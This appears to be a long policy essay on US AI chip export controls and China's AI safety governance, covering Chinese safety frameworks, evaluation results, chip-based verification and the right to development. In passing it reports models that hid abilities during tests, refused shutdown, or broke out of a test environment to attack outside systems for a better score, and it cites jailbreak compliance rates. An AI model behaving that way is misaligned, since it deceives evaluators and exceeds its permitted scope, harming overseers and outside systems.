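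Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory, has argued that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the 45-degree law, after the line the two would trace on a graph. He also chairs a new national group on AI safety standards. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. A test done in Shanghai could then count in California. This would be a strong shared norm, and it would require American officials to trust a Chinese laboratory's work.

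### Export controls as a safety risk

TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a version of the government's own framework each September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is not mandatory, but Wen told Chinese television that it serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

Clause 2.1.4(c) says that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and "maliciously" cut off the global AI supply chain. It warns that users could lose access to chips, software, tools and services as a result. The clause is in the chapter on AI's inherent safety risks, which also covers models that deceive their testers or refuse to shut down.

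The Chinese word for "safety" also covers security, so its use here may seem odd to an American reader. A hospital that relies on an AI service has a real problem if a foreign government switches the service off. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, calls the clause the most noteworthy in the document. It argues that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping human control, while China also sees a risk to the order of the state and society, caused partly by American controls. It adds that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

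TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* already warned in 2024 of a cut-off of chips, software and tools. The 2026 version adds services, which fits a period when American companies and officials were also closing off access to models.

Over the same two years the framework moved closer to Western concerns about catastrophic risk. The first version referred in general terms to sharing best practices and building a broad consensus. The third calls for research into consensus rules on catastrophic AI risks, and warns that AI may be starting to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It also describes models that hid their abilities during tests, and one case in which a model broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. Resentment of the controls evidently did not stop the committee from including these points. In November 2025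 *China Daily* (2025) quoted an expert who praised the second version for "further aligning with international norms".

### How the frameworks compare

The Chinese government's framework covers far more than a typical Western company's, including unlawful content, labour and ethics, while American debates concentrate on how powerful a model is. The two sides differ even more in how they decide that something is dangerous.

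| | TC260's framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Western company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Guidance that regulators may use as a benchmark | Voluntary | Company policies, with American and European legal deadlines approaching in mid-2026 |
| What decides the level of risk | Where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it | Dangerous abilities, with yellow and red lines | Dangerous abilities, sometimes without numerical thresholds |
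| Levels | Five, from low to extremely serious | Green, yellow and red | Vary by company |

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, explains the five levels. They suit a regulator deciding how closely to watch a chatbot in a bank and another in a school. They work less well for a model still inside a laboratory, which scores low on scale of use because it has no customers. OpenAI's agents were at that stage when they attacked Hugging Face. The Chinese scheme also considers how intelligent a system is, so a regulator could still rate such a model as dangerous, but a threshold based on what the model can do would be more direct.

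Western frameworks also have weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies with the help of outside reviewers. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having "weak teeth". They sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. A Chinese company that adopted the average Western framework word for word would therefore take on few firm obligations.

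### What Chinese developers test and publish

Safety practices differ more than the documents do. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

That count measures publication, and some companies test without publishing. In 2025 Vincent Chow reported in the *South China Morning Post* that DeepSeek had tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. He cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and DeepSeek did not release the results. Private tests can make a model safer, but other developers cannot learn from them or check them, so they do little to establish a shared norm.

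The models themselves look worse in tests. In the US government's test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests when a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around refusals) was used, compared with 8% for American models. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, says that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That figure matches one in the same government evaluation, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

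The jailbreak figure comes from testing one model with one jailbreak technique. It doesn't measure how much the answers would help a criminal, and a company's own website may block requests that the model alone would accept. Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss as an artifact of the test method. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than leading American models.

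Chinese testers have found similar faults. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested models that write software and concluded that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers an earlier round, which found high risks but left most of the models unnamed, so a Chinese company can learn its results without its customers finding out.

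Newer results are mixed. Concordia AI, which runs an independent platform for evaluating frontier models, reported that in the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had passed a key threshold. AI Safety in China (2026) reported both findings, and also that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages. Anthropic released Mythos the same way, so at least one Chinese company has adopted a very recent American practice.

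### Whether exclusion explains the gap

Chinese developers' interest in safety norms grew after the chip controls of October 2022, which is not what we would expect if exclusion from chips had made them reject those norms. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a Concordia AI report, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the six months to spring 2024, and said their quality and relevance had increased substantially. The company commitments, the safety association and all three versions of the government framework came later.

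Interest might have grown faster without the controls, and dates alone cannot rule that out. Comparing Chinese companies with each other is more useful, since all of them face the chip rules. Washington put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, which gave it more cause for resentment than most. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that by that December Zhipu was sharing more about how it assesses risks. DeepSeek, which was not on the list, published less. Zhipu wants foreign customers, and that may explain its openness better than its feelings about Washington do.

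Access to plenty of chips does not produce good safety practice either. Meta and xAI can buy all the Nvidia chips they can afford, and they too updated their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

Legal requirements also seem to have a strong influence on what companies do in China. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute placed no Chinese company in their top three, but praised several for practices that Chinese rules require or encourage, including incident reporting and labels on AI-generated content. Compliance Week, a trade publication, points out that the security assessments China already requires cover a model's outputs, and that regulators could extend them to dangerous abilities without any new legal theory. Regulators would need standards for what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must file. If this is right, Beijing could close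 much of the publication gap with an order, whatever happens to the chip rules.

Singer and colleagues describe economic growth as the Chinese leadership's first concern. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. AI Safety in China notes that a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI safety but created no new duties for developers.

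These priorities shifted in 2026. In May three Chinese agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, calls the world's first. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, urged particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports all three developments. Wang's warning followed the summer's frightening incidents in America, which seem to have influenced Chinese regulators more than any change in chip policy.

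A shortage of chips could still make safety practice worse even if it caused no resentment. In Lawfare, two American writers say that virtually every AI researcher they met in China complained about a lack of compute. Safety tests need compute too, and their cost does not shrink in proportion to the developer's budget. Astral Codex Ten estimates $25 million of testing for OpenAI, more than four times the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's final training run for V3. DeepSeek would surely test more cheaply, but the comparison suggests why a poorer laboratory might test less.

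The cost of compute explains the weak refusals less well. V3's final tuning, the stage at which developers usually teach a model to refuse, took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Ten times that would still have been a tiny share of V3's total cost. Good refusal training also needs skilled people and carefully written examples, which are expensive, but American law doesn't restrict them. Publishing a test that the company has already run costs almost nothing.

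A developer that has fallen behind may also skip safety work to catch up, as in the Armstrong model of the race. If chip denial keeps Chinese companies behind, it adds to that pressure. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and Zhipu's growing openness shows that a trailing company does not always respond this way. The evidence suggests that exclusion explains little of the silence about test results and perhaps some of why the testing is thin, while Chinese regulation and company priorities explain more.

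### Checks built into chips

The argument about technical separation does not depend on Chinese motives. Suppose the two countries agreed to test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations before going further. Each would want to know that the other was not training such a model in secret, and could not learn this from the other's published safety policies.

Researchers have proposed that a chip could show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take no more than 10 milliseconds in total, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A more ambitious design would have chips record fingerprints of the model at intervals during training. An inspector could later rerun a short stretch of the training and check whether the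 fingerprints match what the developer declared.

Both methods work only on chips that have the feature, which supports Jeffrey Ding's warning about tighter controls. The more Chinese developers switch to Huawei chips, the less anyone can learn from a feature built into American chips.

By a rough calculation, a secret training run at the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would need only about 3% of the chips Chinese companies will make in 2026, and no American chip would record any of it. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision usual in training, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. The run would then occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies will make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026.

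The calculation overstates the usefulness of Chinese chips, since DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend in 2025. For now, much of the most demanding Chinese work probably still runs on Nvidia's chips, so checks built into those chips would catch more than the production figures suggest. But smuggled and older chips also lack such checks, and the United States cannot add new circuits to chips already in China.

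Monitoring is easier to impose on rented chips. When a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre with new Nvidia chips, the owner or the American government could require monitoring as a condition of use. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals, which may lengthen the American lead but also moves training to places that Americans cannot see. A defender of the controls can answer that a much smaller Chinese training programme is safer than a larger one under observation, which is reasonable if the controls do keep the programme small.

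Selling China chips with built-in checks might not have worked anyway. TC260 lists backdoors in chips among the risks to computing infrastructure, because an attacker could use them to steal a model or interrupt its training. A feature that reports a chip's location or activity to a foreign government would look very much like a backdoor. China would be more likely to accept a design that both countries could inspect and that Huawei and Nvidia each built into their own chips. Chip controls do not rule out such a design, but Huawei's engineers would have to work on it with people whose government is trying to limit Huawei's output.

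Some checks need no special hardware. Large data centres use a lot of electricity, and inspectors can count the machines inside them. Anyone can test a model once its developer publishes the weights. The Lawfare writers report that British and American evaluators jointly assessed Kimi K3 and judged it roughly equal to American frontier models of six months earlier. Publishing weights therefore allows some verification, though it reveals nothing about models that a company keeps to itself.

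### Denied access to American models

China's exclusion extends beyond hardware. Anthropic already barred users in China from Claude, and in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China, regardless of what they want to use Claude for. Chhabra told the Senate subcommittee that no other frontier AI company had gone so far.

The US government went further for a few weeks in 2026. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* that the reasons for the order remained disputed. One report, citing a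 single source, said officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. Taken literally, the order would also have kept a Chinese citizen working on AI safety in California from studying those models.

Mythos is a hard case because it can be used to fix security flaws as well as exploit them. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, using the model, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. Chinese banks and power companies also have flaws to fix. China has reportedly asked for access to Mythos, and its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that the model could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure.

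A request for such a model could come from people who want to repair Chinese software, people who want to attack American software, or a developer who wants to distil the model. Anthropic cannot tell which by asking, so refusing access is easier to defend than refusing to share a safety test. China still gets some of the benefit, because Chinese users of Firefox receive the same repairs as everyone else, but flaws in software that only Chinese organisations use stay unrepaired.

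The greater harm to shared norms is to evaluation. Shanghai AI Laboratory could compare Chinese and Western models in 2025 because it could run both. If Chinese testers cannot use the newest American models, they cannot check American claims about safety, and Zhou's proposal for mutual recognition would amount to asking China to accept foreign results on trust. American testers face no such obstacle with Kimi K3. A supervised arrangement could reduce this imbalance. For instance, Chinese evaluators might submit tests for Anthropic to run while a neutral institute observes, without getting unrestricted access to the model.

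Being shut out of Mythos does not seem to have made Beijing less interested in safety. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, published as the May 2026 summit began, credited the model with putting AI safety back on the agenda between the two governments. Two months later, at the Shanghai conference, Xi called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for early-warning and emergency systems, in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A country can want rules more because someone else has the dangerous system. It will also want to help write them, and China was founding its own organisation for that purpose at the conference where Xi spoke.

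## The right to development as an objection to chip denial

The organisation that China founded in Shanghai in July 2026 is based partly on the moral claim that no country may keep others from a technology they need in order to develop. This contradicts the fifth premise, that the leader is entitled to withhold chips. Chinese officials have made the claim at the United Nations for years, against technology restrictions in general, and their main texts do not discuss buying time for AI safety. But if the claim is right, chip denial is unjust even if it achieves everything its defenders promise.

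### What the UN documents say

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Right to Development* on 4 December 1986. The declaration calls development "an inalienable human right" and gives states a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development". According to the UN's history of the declaration, 146 states voted for it, eight abstained, and only the United States voted against. The right belongs to "every human person and all peoples", and nothing in the text entitles a government to buy a particular product.

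In 2021 China proposed a UN resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which is more relevant to chips. Zhang (2021), in *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution*, reported that it was China's first proposal for a UN arms-control measure in 30 years. The resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, whereas the 1986 declaration gave the right to development to persons and peoples.

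Those words come from the preamble. The operative part is much weaker. It urges states not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", which does not cover a government that refuses to sell chips it never promised to sell. The preamble also objects to "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries", but the resolution never mentions AI or semiconductors.

An April 2022 submission by China's foreign ministry, *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses*, accuses "certain countries" of blocking normal technology transfer in fields including AI and semiconductors. It says that China, "the largest developing country", is also a victim. The submission predates the first AI chip controls by six months, so it must refer to earlier restrictions.

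Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after Washington published its second round of chip rules. The Initiative says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Chinese officials presumably drafted the Initiative before they saw the new rules, but it clearly objects to that kind of policy.

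In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted another Chinese resolution, on helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" and covers only non-military AI. The United States co-sponsored it and evidently saw no conflict with its chip controls, which it justified on military grounds. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued a year later at a conference in Shanghai, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization.

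| Document | What it claims | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration on the Right to Development, 1986 | Development is a human right | 146 for, 1 against, 8 abstentions |
| Peaceful-uses resolution, 2021 | States have a right to exchange peaceful technology | 78 for, 53 against, 32 abstentions |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Countries have equal rights to develop and use AI | China's own statement, no vote |
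| Capacity-building resolution, 2024 | Richer countries should help poorer ones to use AI | No vote needed, more than 140 co-sponsors |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | AI is an international public good | Conference document, no UN vote |

China gets nearly universal support when it asks for help for poorer countries and much less when it objects to export restrictions. The 78 votes for the 2021 resolution came from about two-fifths of the UN's members. *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 27 co-sponsors, including China, Russia, Cuba, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Such General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the votes show how widely governments share the claim but do not establish that American law violates a legal duty.

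### The World AI Cooperation Organization in late 2026

Representatives of 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders and describes the organisation as outside the UN system. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing. The next day he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

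No G7 or European Union member signed the World AI Cooperation Agreement in July, according to The Business Times' *Waico* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined on 31 July, and by November there were 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Klerk, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date of both the Russian decree and the agreement's entry into force, and may have confused the two.

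The organisation is meant to help members share experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, which averages fewer than ten a year for each country. Ten places could help a health ministry that has no AI specialists, but they would not provide it with chips.

China has few chips to spare. In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former American official, observed that there was no noteworthy cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China. For now China can offer poorer countries training and free models more easily than computing power.

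### The argument and its weak points

Put as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every people has a right to develop.
2. Development now depends on advanced AI, and therefore on the chips that run it.
3. A state may not deliberately block what other peoples need in order to develop.
4. Chip denial does this.

It follows that chip denial is wrong, even if it makes AI safer.

The second premise holds for some uses more than others. A clinic that wants software to read X-rays can manage with a small model and a few ordinary chips. Most countries have airlines but don't build airliners, and most will likewise develop without training a frontier model.

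The third premise covers both refusing to sell chips to China and stopping others from selling them. Washington does the first when it stops Nvidia from shipping to Shanghai. Many people think a country may choose its customers, at least when lives are not at stake. Washington did the second when its rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. This is harder to defend as a choice of customers, because neither company was American. The foreign ministry objects to the second action in its 2022 submission, where it accuses certain countries of pressing others to obstruct trade with China.

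### Poorer countries and China

The argument is sometimes about poorer countries and sometimes about China, and the two claims need separate answers.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule is the best example of harm to poorer countries. Virginia Lee (2025), a Hong Kong solicitor, objected in the *China Daily* article *New AI-chip curbs exhibit US' omnipresent specter of 'national security'* that the rule exempted 18 "trusted" nations while restricting more than 120 others, and called this "technological elitism". Most of the restricted countries had no frontier AI company and posed no threat to an American lead. Washington restricted them mainly because chips sold to them might serve Chinese companies.

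A draft American rule that leaked in March 2026 would have gone further in some ways. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes three tiers based on the number of Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 would face the lightest rules. Larger ones would need American approval in advance, and the buyer might have to reveal its customers and the design of its models. A project with more than 200,000 chips would also need security assurances from its government and matching investment in American AI. The Fudan analysis warns that American officials could inspect data centres abroad, which would create a US "enclave" on another country's soil.

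The Commerce Department withdrew the draft within days, so the analysis describes a policy that never took effect. But the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres added licence requirements for several countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, two of the Shanghai organisation's founders. They have reason to complain that they face restrictions because of a rivalry between other countries.

China's own claim is weaker in one respect, because China already has a great deal of AI. Its core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua, and its best models trail American ones by months. Chinese hospitals and factories can use those models today. Denial makes AI scarcer and more expensive for them, which is a real harm in a country of 1.4 billion people whose average income is still far below America's. But the controls mainly threaten China's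 place at the frontier, and a right to develop does not obviously include a right to match the richest country in the most advanced technology.

The United States could also satisfy the first claim but not the second. It could sell chips freely to Ethiopia, pay for data centres in Nigeria and give universities in Laos cheap access to American models while keeping China short of chips. Tracking where chips go would make this easier, but it would reintroduce some of the intrusion that the Fudan analysis objects to.

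### Whether the right outranks safety

A person can accept that AI is dangerous and that a lead could be used to make it safer, and still object that chip denial violates a right to development. The objection succeeds only if that right outranks any safety gained, as the right to a fair trial outranks the convenience of convicting a likely murderer without one.

If the right to development is absolute in this way, it forbids too many restrictions. A country that needs electricity could demand equipment for enriching uranium, and a country with a poor vaccine industry could demand samples of smallpox. The Chinese government does not treat the right as absolute. In its 2022 submission, it asks states to "strike a balance" between export controls and peaceful uses, and the 2021 resolution leaves non-proliferation obligations in place.

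Once the right to development has to be balanced against danger, the disagreement is about how dangerous frontier AI is and how much denying chips reduces that danger. A catastrophe would also end the development of everyone it killed, in Ethiopia and China as much as in California, so someone who cares about the right to development could accept a short delay to reduce the risk of one.

The length of the delay then matters a great deal. Suppose better chips would add 1% to a country's income every year. Two years of denial would cost it about 2% of one year's income, while permanent denial would cost it 1% every year. Amodei's argument about buying time requires only a temporary denial. The lasting lead he hoped for in his January 2025 essay comes closer to permanent denial, and the right to development is a much stronger objection to it. The American chip rules do not distinguish between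 the two, since they contain no date or safety milestone after which China could buy freely.

The right to development also supports demanding a say in the decision. People everywhere bear the risk that an American company's AI will go wrong, and nobody has asked most of them whether they accept it. Giving them chips would not give them a say, but letting their governments help set safety limits might.

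### Nuclear weapons for North Korea

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei called selling AI chips to China "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Harvey (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm*. If the comparison holds, the right to development is a weak objection to chip denial, because few people think that right entitles a poor country to nuclear weapons.

AI chips are more like centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, than like nuclear weapons. The same centrifuges can produce fuel for an ordinary power station, which contains up to about 5% of the type of uranium that splits most easily, or material for a bomb, which needs about 90%. Likewise, the same chips can run a hospital's software or help plan a cyberattack.

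Governments dealt with this problem through a bargain as well as denial. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections. In return, the treaty promised them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. China's 2021 resolution repeats that phrase but applies it to peaceful technology in general.

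Chip denial offers China no such bargain. Washington does not offer a reliable supply of the best chips in return for inspections of Chinese companies or limits adopted by Beijing. The H200 rule of January 2026 allowed some sales, but in return for money rather than restraint, and Washington can change the terms at any time.

In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two modern reactors for North Korea, the country in Amodei's comparison, if it froze and eventually dismantled its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed before the reactors were finished, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. A defender of chip denial can fairly conclude that bargains with hostile governments fail, but the example doesn't show that such governments are owed nothing, since the United States did offer North Korea a bargain.

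Washington has made something like a nuclear bargain with other buyers. In 2025 it allowed two Gulf companies, one Saudi and one Emirati, to buy as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the United Arab Emirates accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment. But Washington sets these conditions and checks compliance itself, while an international agency inspects nuclear sites under a treaty that applies to all its members.

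The treaty also has limits that support Amodei's argument. Its promise of exchange covers only peaceful use by countries that meet their own obligations under it. In practice, suppliers sell reactors and fuel much more readily than enrichment plants. By analogy, the United States might withhold chips but let China use American models, which would be like selling electricity. The treaty also treats countries unequally, and China itself has benefited from this as one of the five recognised nuclear powers.

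### Su Ruolin and Jia Kai on the nuclear analogy

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, go further and reject the nuclear analogy as a guide to policy. They argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy") that it rests on two mistakes.

The first is to treat AI as the next nuclear technology because both are revolutionary. Su and Jia point out that two technologies can each stand out from the others of their time without resembling each other. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a few well-defined uses, while AI depends heavily on open research and nobody can list its uses in advance. They think AI is more like solar power, which spreads through many small decisions.

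The risks differ as well. A nuclear inspector knows what to look for but not where it is. Su and Jia write that AI regulators and developers, by contrast, share a "common ignorance", because neither can predict what will go wrong or where. They conclude that a single strict authority is poorly suited to AI, and that limiting access would widen the gap between countries with AI and those without it.

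The second mistake is to treat the rivalry between the United States and China as a new Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded with each other, whereas American and Chinese companies depend on the same supply chains. Su and Jia see the Diffusion Rule as a Cold War-style policy, and argue that blockades push the target to make its own substitutes. They also warn that talk of a non-proliferation treaty for AI could make countries race to develop the technology before the rules shut them out.

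That warning is worth taking seriously, but the paper is less convincing about chips. Su and Jia say that nuclear controls worked because bombs need scarce materials and large facilities that are easy to monitor, while AI needs algorithms, data and computing power, which spread easily. This is true of algorithms but much less true of the best chips, which only a few factories in the world can make. Su and Jia also write that AI controls should target the important components through which the technology spreads, not its final uses. Chips are such a component, so this is roughly the reasoning behind chip controls.

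The paper also notes that frightening events such as the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments into nuclear agreements, and that AI had seen no comparable crisis. The paper was written in 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack was far less dangerous than the missile crisis, but it makes the paper's call to calm public fears about AI harder to accept. Not knowing what will go wrong can also be a reason for more caution.

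### Refusing exports, in Washington and Beijing

The simplest objection to the Chinese claim is that countries have always decided what to sell abroad. In its 2022 submission, Beijing accepts that states have a "sovereign right to export controls" and objects only to using it for ideological or geopolitical ends. It suggests that the General Assembly set up a new body, open to all countries, to discuss common control lists. This would answer the complaint about fairness, but negotiations among 193 countries would probably take longer than the few years in which Amodei expects the danger to peak.

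Another objection is that armies can use chips as well as hospitals. Lee replies that nearly all technologies and resources have military uses, including oil and minerals. She is right that a possible military use is not enough to justify an embargo, since that standard would also rule out trade in steel. But some goods are more useful to militaries than others, and it is difficult to keep a chip in civilian use once it has been delivered. The Fudan analysis cites an American critic of the H200 rule, Maxwell Roberts, who doubts that the Commerce Department can verify how buyers use the chips.

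China has used the same argument about military use to justify controls on its own exports. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for both electric cars and missiles. Some European car suppliers had to stop production that spring while they waited for approval. In October it announced wider rules, which called for case-by-case review of rare earths meant for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended the wider rules a month later, after a deal with Washington. The Commerce Ministry told critics that the controls are not bans and that it would approve eligible civilian applications.

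That distinction is fair if Beijing grants the approvals, since American law presumes denial for the strongest chips. But Beijing's rare-earth controls and draft licences for AI models show that it accepts that a state may hold back important technology for its own security. This weakens Beijing's own claim to a right to development, but not the claim of an Ethiopian hospital, which has no part in such controls.

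Amodei instead answers that China can have the benefits of AI without the chips. "Everyone should be able to benefit from AI," he wrote in his January 2025 essay. He can say that if Chinese patients get the new drugs and Chinese farmers get the better crops, nobody has blocked their development.

The Global AI Governance Initiative asserts a right to develop AI as well as to use it. A country that only uses foreign AI has to accept the owner's prices and conditions, and may lose access without warning. For example, Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies keeps a Chinese-owned cancer laboratory from using Claude to look for drugs. Amodei could reply that cheaper medicines would still reach China through ordinary trade. But as long as his own company turns that laboratory away, he is relying on others to keep his promise that China can share in the benefits.

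## Charges of bad motive and the use of Western critics in Chinese media

Some Chinese replies do not dispute any of the buy-time argument's five premises. Writers in the Chinese press and the AI industry say that Anthropic talks about danger to protect its business, and state media quote famous Americans who also dislike the chip controls. Neither kind of reply shows that denying China chips fails or that the United States would waste a lead, but a reader who finds them convincing will trust the argument less.

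### Three alleged aims

On 30 May 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic published *2028*, Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published a reply in English. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, Liang and Hu (2026) call *2028* closer to lobbying than to independent research. They allege that Anthropic describes Chinese AI as dependent on American chips and on distillation to make itself look superior, and that it wants Washington to hold back its competitors and help it sell more abroad.

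As evidence, Liang and Hu cite job advertisements from March and April in which Anthropic offered "geopolitical analysts" up to $295,000 a year. One of these analysts was to brief people in government. Liang and Hu think a technology company should not advise Washington on how to contain China. They attribute Anthropic's behaviour to "anxiety" about cheap Chinese models and suggest that it lower its prices instead.

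Liang and Hu say they are "setting aside the merits of these proposals", and they never mention safety. They write that Anthropic recommended tougher measures rather than dialogue, although Anthropic's paper has a section supporting talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. They therefore respond to the controls and to the company, but not to the argument that a lead over China gives more time for AI safety.

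Their point about foreign sales is the strongest of the three. Anthropic does ask the government to promote American AI exports, which would help its revenue but would not obviously give anyone more time to work on alignment. Its stated reason is to deny Chinese technology a foothold in other countries. That is an argument about influence, and the case for buying time for safety does not depend on it.

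The accusation about competitors is only partly convincing. Anthropic would gain if Chinese companies had fewer chips to serve customers, but its closest competitors are American companies such as OpenAI, which a chip shortage in China would not hurt. Anthropic also loses sales by refusing Chinese-owned customers worldwide, though this may earn it some goodwill in Washington.

Liang and Hu say Anthropic's paper makes Chinese AI look dependent, but they leave out that it also credits Chinese laboratories with "world-class, innovative talent". Whether those laboratories depend on American chips and models is a factual question, and several of their leaders have publicly complained about the shortage of chips.

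### Where the price comparison comes from

Liang and Hu support the charge of anxiety with figures from Morph, which they call an American "AI benchmarking company". They say Morph compared 11 leading models and found that generating 50 million tokens costs two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with comparable OpenAI models, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's.

Morph sells AI tools for programmers and, according to its price page (Morph, 2026), runs Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, for paying customers. The comparison probably comes from an earlier version of that page. A copy from June, Wombatech's *What Is an LLM API* (2026), prices a day's work for a coding program that reads 50 million tokens and writes 5 million. If Liang and Hu used this example, they were wrong to say that the models generate 50 million tokens, since the models read that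 many and generate only 5 million.

The table gives the cost of that day's work. The figures for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are calculated from Morph's list prices.

| Model | Cost per day | Cost of Claude Opus 4.8 relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $400 | 0.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $375 | |
| GPT-5.4 | $200 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.2 | $157.50 | 2.4 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $26.10 | 14 times |
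| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $8.40 | 45 times |

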